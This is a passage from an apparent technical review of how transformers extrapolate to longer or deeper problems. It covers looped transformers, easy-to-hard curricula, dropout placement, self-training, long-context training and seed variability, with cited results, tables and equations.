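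The training data needed grew about tenfold with each added hop, from about 20,000 questions for two hops to 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, 20,000 questions were enough again. The extra data was therefore needed mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations multiplies by 20 with each hop.

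### Why the short method can be hard to learn

Even if a model has enough layers for a method, training may not find it. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the model must work out where an item ends up after $k$ shuffles given in the input, alternating with $k$ hidden shuffles that the model has to learn. A transformer can solve the task with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, or five layers for $k = 16$, by doubling the number of shuffles it has combined from one layer to the next.

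If all the training examples have the full $k$ steps, however, the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with $k$. A model that had learned 15 of 16 hidden shuffles but nothing about the last would still do no better than chance. Partial progress doesn't lower the loss, so training gets no signal that the model is improving. The proof covers learners that rely on averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent.

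Easier examples remove this obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained a five-layer model on one-step examples, then on examples with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Each stage taught one more layer to combine two results from the layer before, and the final model solved 16-step examples perfectly. Mixing easy and hard examples from the start also worked. A standard transformer learned four steps from a mixture of one-, two- and four-step examples, but not from four-step examples alone. The theory uses a simplified transformer in which some matrices are fixed in advance.

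Examples that are too hard for the model can do harm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, asked models which points in a graph are connected. In their simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance covered, so $L$ layers can handle distances of at most $3^L$ links, or 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

Two-layer standard transformers trained to predict which points in random 20-point graphs are connected by a path were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They got almost no graphs entirely right when each graph consisted of two separate ten-point chains, although no distance in these chains exceeds nine links. Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to training graphs with distances of more than nine links. The model can't follow such a long path to its end, so it lowers its loss by guessing that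 two points are connected if both have many links. When the researchers removed these graphs from the training data, the models learned to follow the links.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. If $f$ is the block and $h^{(0)}$ contains the token vectors at the start, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = f\big(h^{(r)}\big), \qquad r = 0, \ldots, R-1$$

A block of four layers that runs eight times performs as many serial steps as 32 layers, but has only the parameters of four. At test time, the same block can run 20 times. Some versions add the original input back in at every loop so that the model doesn't lose it.

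Looping also makes stored facts available at every step. An ordinary transformer may store a fact in its early layers, where a later step can't reach it. Kohli and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions about facts the model had seen in training, but never in a two-hop question. An ordinary eight-layer transformer got none of these questions right however long it trained. It found the intermediate entity only around the seventh layer, too late for a second lookup. A four-layer block run twice, which takes the same amount of computation, learned to answer them.

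Developers have to choose how many loops to use in training, and the choice affects extrapolation. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compared four schedules on inputs shorter than 20 symbols, then tested the models on lengths from 20 to 60. The spread in this table is the standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points:

| Loops in training | Binary addition: accuracy | Spread | Copying: accuracy | Spread |
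|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 | 62.3% | 27.7 |
| Equal to the input length | 22.1% | 9.9 | 68.7% | 13.2 |
| Input length, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 5.9 | 55.9% | 8.5 |
| Learned random schedule | 45.0% | 2.7 | 43.2% | 2.7 |

These figures use the best number of loops for each input, which a real user wouldn't know. With a fixed schedule, models that were equally good at trained lengths could extrapolate far or fail just beyond those lengths. Varying the number of loops made results more consistent across seeds, probably because the model has to give the same answer after 12 loops as after 13. On copying, though, the learned schedule made the models consistently worse.

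A looped model also needs a rule for when to stop at test time. Kohli and colleagues stop when another loop barely changes the output probabilities and the model is fairly confident. With the first condition alone, their models often stopped too early. Ouro, a family of looped language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, decides when to stop with a gate trained on how much one more loop helps, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026).

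### Three tests on deeper problems

Earlier tests of reasoning at greater depth had mixed results. Kohli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which transformers solved multi-step problems by matching parts of them to familiar patterns, a method that failed as the problems got more complex. In 2022, another group improved results on longer and deeper problems by adding copy gates and a different form of attention to a transformer with shared layers.

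Three studies from 2026 trained looped models on shallow problems and tested them on deeper ones. Two of them are Chen's *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* and *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Training depth | Test depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Recalling a chain of stored facts | Up to 16 hops | 24 hops | Deepest level reached with 8 training loops |
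| Chen | Finding a path in a graph | 1 to 5 hops | 8 hops | 100% |
| Chen | Finding a path in a graph | 1 to 5 hops | 10 hops | About 50% (chance) |
| Chen | Evaluating nested true-or-false expressions | 1 to 8 levels | 14 levels | Over 90% |
| Chen | Inferring family relations from text | 2 to 5 hops | 7 hops | At least 66% |
| Yang | Finding connected points in a graph | Paths of 4 points | Paths of 16 points | Every pair correct |

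#### Recalling chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations. Their curriculum began with single facts and two-hop questions, and added another hop only when the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions with the current number of hops. A four-layer block with six training loops learned to answer 13-hop questions this way, and one with eight loops learned to answer 16-hop questions. Both models learned about two hops per loop, so they don't seem to have used doubling.

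With the same number of loops as in training, none of the models did well on deeper questions. With more loops, the model trained with six reached 17 hops and the model trained with eight reached 24, but models trained with four or fewer gained nothing. In a related comparison, Kohli and colleagues count a depth as reached at 60% accuracy, so reaching a depth may not mean near-perfect accuracy.

The eight-loop model's advantage came partly from deeper training questions. When every model trained on questions of up to 12 hops, the model trained with six loops reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19. A model whose number of training loops varied randomly between two and eight also reached 19. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers learned more hops than four-layer ones but didn't extrapolate beyond the hops they had learned.

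Extra loops eventually made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. The correct answer's score, relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, rose to a peak and then declined. The peak was lower for deeper questions, which left less room for error. Training with random loop counts slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Models did much better in an earlier version of the experiment, where those trained on 40 hops did well at 80, but they were using a shortcut: guessing the answer from the last few relations alone. This worked because if two people have the same boss, everything above them in the chain is the same too, so after many hops the starting point hardly matters. Kohli and colleagues then made every relation one-to-one, so that different starting points always lead to different answers.

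#### Graphs, logic and family relations

In Chen's graph task, the model has to determine whether a path leads from one point to another. A mask lets each point attend only to its neighbours, so information travels one hop per loop. An eight-hop question therefore needs at least eight loops, and with seven the model can only guess. Given enough loops, accuracy was perfect up to 8 hops, but at 10 hops it fell to chance, even with 20 loops.

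The number of loops therefore didn't cause the collapse. Increasing the size of the model's vectors from 128 to 256 entries raised accuracy at 10 hops to 84%, and with 384 entries it was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. At 12 hops, every version was still at chance.

Training the model to give the right answer after every loop, instead of only after the last, removed this gain. Such models scored 65 to 70% on 12-hop questions after a single loop, before information from 12 links away could have arrived. They had presumably learned to guess from features such as the number of links, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments. They were back at chance on 10-hop questions.

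A learned stopping rule didn't help either. It used an average of about three loops for one-hop questions and only 4.5 for those with 8 to 12 hops, and accuracy was at chance from 8 hops on. The average is only a rough measure of how far information travelled, because points can stop at different times.

Accuracy declined more gradually on the other two tasks, where no mask restricts attention. Chen saw little overthinking, unlike Kohli and colleagues. The gate in Chen's models, which initially keeps 88% of the previous state at each loop, may explain the difference, although the tasks differ too.

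#### A theorem about extra loops

Yang and colleagues explain mathematically why extra loops first help and then hurt. Their model has to say, for every pair of points in a graph, whether a path connects them. It repeats a single attention layer, and each loop triples the distance that information has travelled. After $t$ loops, its state is

$$X_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

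Each multiplication by the matrix $P$ spreads information one link further. $E$ is a matrix with every entry equal to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of points, so it says nothing about the graph. Training determines only the number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the model spreads information without distortion, but training with $K$ loops leads to

$$\gamma = \left(1 + \frac{\delta_K}{\kappa}\right)^{-2/(3^K-1)}$$

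Here $\delta_K$ is the error that remains because $K$ loops haven't fully spread the information, and $\kappa$ is one less than the average number of separate parts in a training graph. Because of this error, mixing in a little of $E$ lowers the training loss.

In one experiment, the model trained with 3 loops on graphs that each had eight separate paths of four points. The formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.99998$. After 6 loops, the exponent in the first equation is 364 and over 99% of the information about the graph remains. After 12 loops, the exponent is 265,720 and about 1% remains, so the model would predict connections between points on separate paths. When Yang and colleagues tested the model on two separate paths of 16 points, it got every pair right with 6 loops but failed with too few or too many.

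The minimum number of loops depends on the graph's hardness:

$$\text{hardness} = \log_3\!\left(\frac{\ln\!\big(s\,\tfrac{1+\tau}{1-\tau}\big)}{-\ln\rho}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of points in the largest connected part, $\tau$ is the score above which the model predicts a connection, and $\rho$ is closer to 1 when information spreads more slowly. With $\tau = 0.5$, the hardness is about 2.5 for paths of 4 points and 5.5 for paths of 16, so the model needs three loops for the shorter paths and six for the longer ones.

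The main theorem says how far training can carry. If the hardest training graph has hardness $H$ and the model trains with $K$ loops, there is a number of test loops $T$ at which it solves every graph of the same size with hardness below $T$, where

$$T - K = \Theta\big(H\,3^{K-H}\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides grow at the same rate. Each training loop beyond $H$ therefore roughly triples the guaranteed gain. If $K$ stays close to $H$, a model trained on paths of $s$ points can eventually handle paths of nearly $s^2$ points. The theorem describes what happens as $H$ and the gain grow without limit, so it doesn't give an exact figure for a particular model.

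The assumptions are strong. The model has no softmax in its attention layer and no feed-forward network. Training uses unlimited data and starts from symmetric weights, and the training graphs must meet a regularity condition on how information spreads through them. Yang and colleagues leave softmax attention and limited data to future work.

Training also gets harder with more loops. If $\gamma$ starts at 0.96, the factor in front of the graph information is 0.2 for four loops but less than one in a million for six, where the training signal almost vanishes. In experiments with this starting value, models with up to four loops trained well, while those with six or eight made almost no progress. Ten times more computation was enough for six loops but not for eight. Starting $\gamma$ closer to 1 solved the problem for both.

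### A new ability or more time?

Most of this evidence suggests that extra loops at test time only give a model more time to apply a rule it has already learned. Kohli and colleagues' models gained nothing from extra loops when they had learned only two hops, but they did benefit later in the curriculum, after they had learned a rule they could repeat. One model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn up to four hops, then learned up to 19 with very few additional steps. Chen's models that had learned to guess from shortcuts couldn't solve deeper problems however many loops they ran.

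Sharing layers during training also changes which rule the model learns. In Kohli and colleagues' two-hop test, the looped model beat the ordinary one without extra loops. But looping isn't always necessary. On Chen's nested expressions, an ordinary transformer with over six times as many parameters averaged 97% on deeper problems, compared with 95% for the looped model.

### Large pretrained models

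Looped language models with billions of parameters do not always benefit from extra loops. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested Ouro, which was trained with four loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 65.4% with four loops to 62.0% with six, and the 1.4-billion-parameter version's fell by 14 points over the same range. Recurrent-OLMo-2 kept its accuracy when the number of loops changed, but it was tested on only 100 school-level maths problems. Steady accuracy shows that extra loops do no harm, but it does not show that they help with deeper problems.

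Repeating an ordinary model's layers in a loop without further training doesn't work well either. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base got worse at later loops when this was done. The paper's remedy is to train the model further, with one extra learned number that controls how much of the input to mix back in.

Looping seems to help large models with reasoning in general. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarises comparisons at equal training computation, in which looped models had higher loss and recalled fewer facts than ordinary ones but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks don't separate problems by the number of dependent steps, and nobody knows how many steps the problems in the training text required. Kohli and colleagues cite a study of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, that found little evidence of step-by-step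 reasoning inside its loops. They don't claim their results will carry over directly to large language models, because their questions use a tiny vocabulary and contain no irrelevant text.

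## How do training data, duration and regularisation affect extrapolation?

A model can extrapolate well partway through training and badly by the end. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) reports this in transformers with 400 million parameters, trained for about 80,000 steps on texts of 2,048 tokens. The models combined ALiBi with heads that have no positional encoding, a mix that usually extrapolates well. The paper tracks their scores on the RULER benchmark at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

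### Training for longer

The decline in long-input scores depended on regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay, the scores peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then fell. Without it, they peaked at 44,000 steps and reached a value 55% higher, but fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. These results come from the best of three runs for each setting.

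Dropout, another kind of regularisation, sets a random fraction of the numbers in a vector to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. The model with the best version of dropout was already ahead at 12,000 steps. At 44,000 steps it led the model without weight decay by 60%, and it declined much less afterwards.

Vasylenko and colleagues also tried dropout with the sparse attention described earlier, which can give irrelevant tokens zero weight. The RULER scores were:

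| Attention | Regularisation | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Weight decay | 40.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Softmax | Dropout | 44.2 | 34.8 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Sparse | Weight decay | 44.0 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Sparse | Dropout | 48.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 | 13.5 |

Dropout helped with both kinds of attention, so it probably addresses something other than dilution. But even the best model scored less than a third as high at 16,000 tokens as it did at the training length.

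Vasylenko and colleagues call the problem length-based overfitting, because the model fits the training length more and more closely while getting worse at other lengths. The term describes the pattern more than it explains it. It isn't clear why weight decay, which is supposed to reduce overfitting, increases it here.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) gives a more specific explanation for recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, extrapolated until it had trained on about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount usually recommended for its size, and failed after that. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that because the state starts at zero and has only 1,024 tokens in which to develop,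 training covers only some of the states that occur in longer texts, and the model fits those more closely the longer it trains.

To test this, they briefly trained existing models further, starting each text from a nonzero state. Random noise hardly helped. Noise with the same mean and spread as real states worked for the smaller models but not for one with 1.3 billion parameters. The state left over from a different text worked at every size. After 500 steps of this further training, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens kept a stable perplexity up to 128,000 tokens.

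The method worked better the more realistic the starting states were, which is good evidence for the explanation. The benefit was smaller on a copying task, where per-character accuracy at three times the training length rose from 27% to 47%. Transformers have no such state, so the cause of their decline must be at least partly different.

### Where dropout goes

Zhou and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 20% severely harmed extrapolation on addition. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to dropout's usual position in the network, although their own experiments don't include addition.

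A transformer layer first normalises each vector by dividing it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). It then multiplies the result by a learned matrix (a linear layer). Dropout usually comes before the normalisation. It removes a fraction $p$ of the entries and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same.

Suppose the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and $p$ is one half. Dropout might turn it into (2, 0, 2, 0). The average is still 1, but the root mean square has risen from 1 to 1.41, so normalisation gives (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0), with an average of 0.71. After training, dropout is off and the normalised vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the linear layer receives inputs that are 41% larger on average than during training.

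In a real network the mismatch is smaller, because dropout affects only the latest addition to a running total from earlier layers. If that addition has a fraction $\kappa$ of the total's mean square, the average during training is the average in use multiplied by

$$\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, this is 0.91. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that the shift activates the wrong neurons and that attention then passes the errors to later tokens.

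The remedy is to normalise first and apply dropout just before the linear layer. In the example, the linear layer then receives (2, 0, 2, 0) in training and (1, 1, 1, 1) in use, which have the same average. The values still vary more in training than in use. A version called variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD) corrects most of this difference by rescaling and shifting each vector after dropout.

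Vasylenko and colleagues tested the placements on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, using a checkpoint trained on 4,096 tokens. They limited its RoPE layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and let its NoPE layers attend to everything. They then trained it on another billion tokens at the same length, with a dropout rate of 30% where they used dropout. The needle test asks for a fact hidden in a long text. Scores in percent were:

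| Further training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Without weight decay or dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout before linear layers | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

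With dropout before the linear layers, the model found the needle every time in a needle-in-a-haystack test at 64 times its training length. This is the easiest of the RULER tests, though, and the overall RULER score at 32,000 tokens was only about a third of the score at 4,000. Dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length, and the average on ordinary short benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 65.7, or to 67.2 with VPAD. A dropout rate of 10% did not hurt performance on the short benchmarks, but the model then found no needles at 256,000 tokens.

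Averaging the weights of ten checkpoints from the original training run raised the needle score at 8,000 tokens from 0 to 41.2% without further training. This suggests that part of the failure comes from how training ends rather than from the architecture.

### Long examples of a related task

Long examples of one task can help a model extrapolate on another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer transformers with RoPE on short examples of a main task, mixed with longer examples of one or two related tasks:

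| Main task | Longest example | Related task | Longest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Adding without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Reversed subtraction | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding the character that follows a given substring | 32 characters |
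| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 characters | Reversing, and switching case | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 points | Finding the shortest path | 64 points |

In the first row, the related tasks are the two parts of addition, adding without carries and finding the carries. For 387 + 256, written with the digits reversed as 783 + 652, the first task gives 335 and the second gives 011. Together they make 346, which is the correct sum, 643, reversed.

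Models trained only on the main task failed on inputs slightly longer than those they had trained on. Models also trained on longer related tasks often succeeded up to the length of those tasks, but not beyond it. The effect was strongest when the main and related tasks' training lengths were within a factor of two of each other.

Training on long inputs was not enough by itself. Addition did not improve when the longer examples used the same format but only required copying the first number. Long examples of reversing a string did not help with copying one either. These controls also included the later positions, so familiarity with those positions can't explain the gain.

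Results varied between five seeds, and accuracy at the borrowed lengths fluctuated widely during training. Cai and colleagues used these fluctuations to look for parts of the model that both tasks use. They replaced the output of each of the model's 36 attention heads with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. At checkpoints where the main task extrapolated well, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads. Addition paired with copying the first number showed no such pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer.

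Ordinary text may also act as a related task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter language model on reversed addition and on mazes, starting from different checkpoints in its pretraining. Later checkpoints led to better extrapolation. If this holds for larger models, the longest training example of a particular task is a poor guide to how far they can extrapolate on it.

### Training on the model's own answers

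Lee and colleagues extended a model's addition from 16 digits to 100 by repeatedly training it on its own answers to slightly longer problems. They didn't check these answers against the correct sums, so the method depends on most of them being right.

On harder tasks, too many of the model's self-generated training answers were wrong. Lee and colleagues first trained a model to multiply numbers of up to five digits. Mistakes built up over each round of self-training, and after seven rounds the model solved only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems. They then trained five models with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. In one comparison, this raised the accuracy of the new training data from 31% to 93.3%. After they also discarded answers that were too short, the models became nearly perfect on problems up to nine digits by nine digits.

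The method can extend depth as well as length. In mazes with a fixed number of points, models that started with paths of up to 9 hops reached about 30 hops when three models had to agree on each answer. Requiring agreement worked about as well as using a program to check whether the path was valid.

Lee and colleagues needed a supply of harder problems and a way to rank them by difficulty. Both are easy to get for sums but not for most real tasks. The size of each increase in difficulty matters too. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) added two digits per round and found that training on the model's own answers improved addition little or not at all.

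Shin and colleagues got further by building long answers from short ones. If a model knows that 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, joining the pieces gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. This fails when a carry crosses the join, so they discarded such cases. Models that started with numbers of at most seven digits learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. They could also do sums with a carry at the join, presumably because they had learned to carry from other columns.

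The same approach failed when the training data left out a kind of answer. One task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The label for two joined strings was the longer of their two longest runs, so it was wrong whenever a longer run crossed the join. Discarding the wrongly labelled examples left none with these longer runs. When the true run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, accuracy was close to zero.

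Larger increases in training length can work on some tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes a task on which a model trained in the ordinary way extrapolates only to a fixed multiple of its training length. Doubling the length at each stage and training the model on its own answers kept extending the length it could handle.

### Further training on long text

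Commercial developers mostly avoid the need to extrapolate by making longer inputs in-distribution. They train a model on fairly short texts first, which takes less compute, and then continue training on longer ones, often after rescaling RoPE.

SmolLM3 shows how this moves the limit. After the checkpoint used in the dropout experiments, its developers trained it on about 100 billion more tokens and extended its training length to 64,000. Vasylenko and colleagues compared the result with their own version, trained at 8,000 tokens on 1.5 billion more tokens, with VPAD and attention scaling. The test was to learn a task from many examples in the prompt:

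| Input length | Trained up to 64,000 | The same model with YaRN | Trained at 8,000 with VPAD and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 54.5 | 48.1 | 62.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| 128,000 | 4.6 | 83.3 | 74.1 |
| 512,000 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 76.2 |

The model trained on long inputs was better at 64,000 tokens but collapsed at 128,000. With YaRN, the decline began at a longer length. A model that handles very long documents may therefore be no better at extrapolating than one with a short limit. Long documents also don't necessarily contain problems with more dependent steps, so training on them may do little to help a model extrapolate to deeper problems.

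Training on long texts can worsen performance on short inputs. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the context length. Scores on language understanding and on factual questions without supporting text peaked at a context length of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens.

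Their explanation is that training does less to make a model store a fact in its weights if the model can usually find the fact in the text. Part of the decline may simply reflect the short test questions, because the best training length depended partly on the length of the test. These models also trained on long texts from the start, whereas developers usually add long texts late in training. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that the long-context versions of two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, score lower on standard benchmarks than the short-context versions, but those versions differ in more than training length.

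Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varying how many of the documents were from the right subject. With more relevant documents in training, the models did better when a test question came with helpful documents, but worse when it came with misleading ones or none. The number of documents stayed the same, so these differences came from relevance rather than length. Training only the attention layers made the models depend more on the documents, while training only the feed-forward layers made them do better without documents.

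## Can extrapolation be predicted from measurements made during training?

Testing a trained model on long inputs shows whether it extrapolates, but an earlier prediction would help developers choose between runs or decide how large a model to train. No measurement can guarantee extrapolation on every task, because the necessary training length is uncomputable in general, but a measurement could still predict extrapolation correctly for most runs. Researchers usually find such measurements by comparing finished runs, so it matters whether they then tested the predictions on new runs.

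### Loss and accuracy at trained lengths

The most obvious signals are loss and accuracy on in-distribution inputs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how little these can reveal. They trained the same small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the seed, on two tasks:

- Counting: given two numbers such as 5 and 9, the model writes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training covered sequences of up to 30 numbers and the test used 60, with 250 seeds for each model size.
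- Addition with reversed digits and index hints: training covered up to 35 digits and the test used 40, with 200 seeds for each size.

The models used RoPE and had up to 12 layers. Judging by their dimensions, the largest had roughly 50 million parameters.

All the models converged on the training lengths, but on longer inputs, the runs at many model sizes split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few runs in between. The one-layer counting models are the clearest evidence against relying on in-distribution accuracy. At every network width, all seeds were nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60.

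*Sometimes I am a Tree* earlier found similar variation between seeds in grammar. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports such variation in transformers that first learn modular arithmetic with a scratchpad and then learn to do without one. Across seeds, models that succeeded in distribution did not always succeed out of distribution. Deeper networks did better out of distribution when the arithmetic was modulo 2, but out-of-distribution performance remained weak modulo 3 and 5.

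The scoring could create two groups artificially, because an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A small difference in accuracy per token then becomes a large difference in the score, as with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also used a measure without a threshold. For each test problem they took the loss on the worst token of the correct answer, then averaged over the set of problems $X$:

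$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_i \big(-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\big)$$

This error changes smoothly if the model's probabilities do. The addition runs still formed two groups, but the split was less clear for counting, where the failed runs were more spread out.

### What a few runs can show

Most studies train between one and five models for each setting. If 30% of seeds extrapolate, the chance that three runs all fail is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. Suppose that successful runs score 95% on long inputs and failed ones 5%, so the average over all seeds is 32%. A study with three seeds would report one of four averages:

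| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 5% |
| 1 | 44% | 35% |
| 2 | 19% | 65% |
| 3 | 3% | 95% |

Two teams could run the same experiment correctly and reach opposite conclusions. A team needs nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Estimating the success rate takes more runs, since even 30 leave a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

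Single runs are also misleading about the effect of model size. Suppose that 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck, and a 55% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. In either case, they would not see that the success rate rises steadily with size.

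Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On counting, they could pick one seed whose accuracy jumped suddenly with model size and another whose accuracy rose smoothly. A seed number has no special meaning, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

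This bears on a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Some researchers think models acquire them at a particular size, and others think the jumps come from scoring methods with thresholds. In these experiments, the jumps in individual runs were real, but the model size at which they happened was partly random.

The success rate is therefore better to forecast than the result of one run, although it too can jump as model size increases. No one-layer counting model extrapolated, while about three-quarters of the two-layer ones did at one width. In addition, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Below such a minimum size, every run fails, and the failures don't indicate how a slightly larger model will perform.

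Larger models don't always succeed more often. When Zhao and colleagues made four-layer counting models wider, average accuracy at length 60 fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the dip came from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't relearned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around that level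 or higher. By contrast, the distribution of loss on training text across seeds had a single smooth peak.

The Qwen experiment shows that larger models can also split despite having similar loss, but it doesn't test extrapolation. Most of each network also started from the same pretrained weights, so the results don't show how much large models would differ if each were trained from scratch.

### Accuracy just past the trained range

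A developer could test each run on problems slightly longer than those in training and keep the run that does best. This can identify runs that fail just beyond the training length. Zhao and colleagues' addition runs already differed sharply at 40 digits, only five more than in training. It's less clear whether success at 40 digits would predict success at 80.

Whether extrapolation can be predicted depends on how accuracy declines as inputs get longer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models had to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. Their accuracy was perfect up to a length close to that of the training data, then fell steeply. A test at a length just below such a drop would not predict it. In other cases the decline is gradual. One recurrent model in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*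 (2026) scored 99.3% at length 40, 86.8% at 80, 59.6% at 160 and 35.0% at 320. A test at length 80 would have shown that this model's accuracy was already falling.

The choice of checkpoint also matters, because accuracy just past the trained range can swing between checkpoints while accuracy within it stays stable. Extrapolation also sometimes worsens late in a long training run. No published study seems to have fixed a rule such as "90% accuracy at 40 digits predicts success at 80" and then tested it on new seeds.

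### Spread between seeds

If different seeds give very different results on longer inputs, one run is a poor guide to the next. In the memory study, the researchers trained recurrent models with seven seeds and kept each seed's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at length 40, which was within the trained range. At length 80, the ordinary models averaged 74.9%, with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points. Choosing checkpoints by in-distribution loss did not remove most of the uncertainty about results on longer inputs.

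A small spread is harder to interpret, because it can mean all the runs succeed or all of them fail. In one variant of the model, the standard deviation fell from 16.7 points at length 160 to 2.9 at length 320, but only because average accuracy dropped from 33% to 23%, close to guessing. Spread is therefore useful only alongside the average. It describes a training set-up rather than an individual run, so it can't show which seeds will succeed. Measuring it also requires several trained models and some longer test inputs.

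### A test that needs no trained model

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) proposes a test that a developer could run before training. The test checks whether one attention head could find the right token at longer lengths using position alone.

The test first chooses attention scores that work at the training length. In the "previous token" task, for example, every position must attend most strongly to the position before it. The test then applies the same scoring rule to a longer input of length $L$, without adjusting it, and counts how often the highest score still falls on the right token:

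$$\alpha_L = \frac{1}{|S_L|} \sum_{i \in S_L} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j \le i} P_L[i,j] = t_L(i)\Big]$$

Here $S_L$ is the set of new positions that the task covers, $P_L[i,j]$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $t_L(i)$ is the position that $i$ should attend to. $\alpha_L$ is the fraction of new positions handled correctly.

With RoPE, a score that peaks at a distance of one token peaks there at every input length, so $\alpha_L = 1$ for the previous-token task. But copying the first half of an input into the second half requires attending back by half the input's length, which is 10 tokens in an input of 20 and 30 in an input of 60. A head whose score peaks at 10 attends to the wrong token in the longer input, so $\alpha_L = 0$. Han and colleagues prove that this failure is unavoidable for a single head whose score depends only on distance and has one highest peak.

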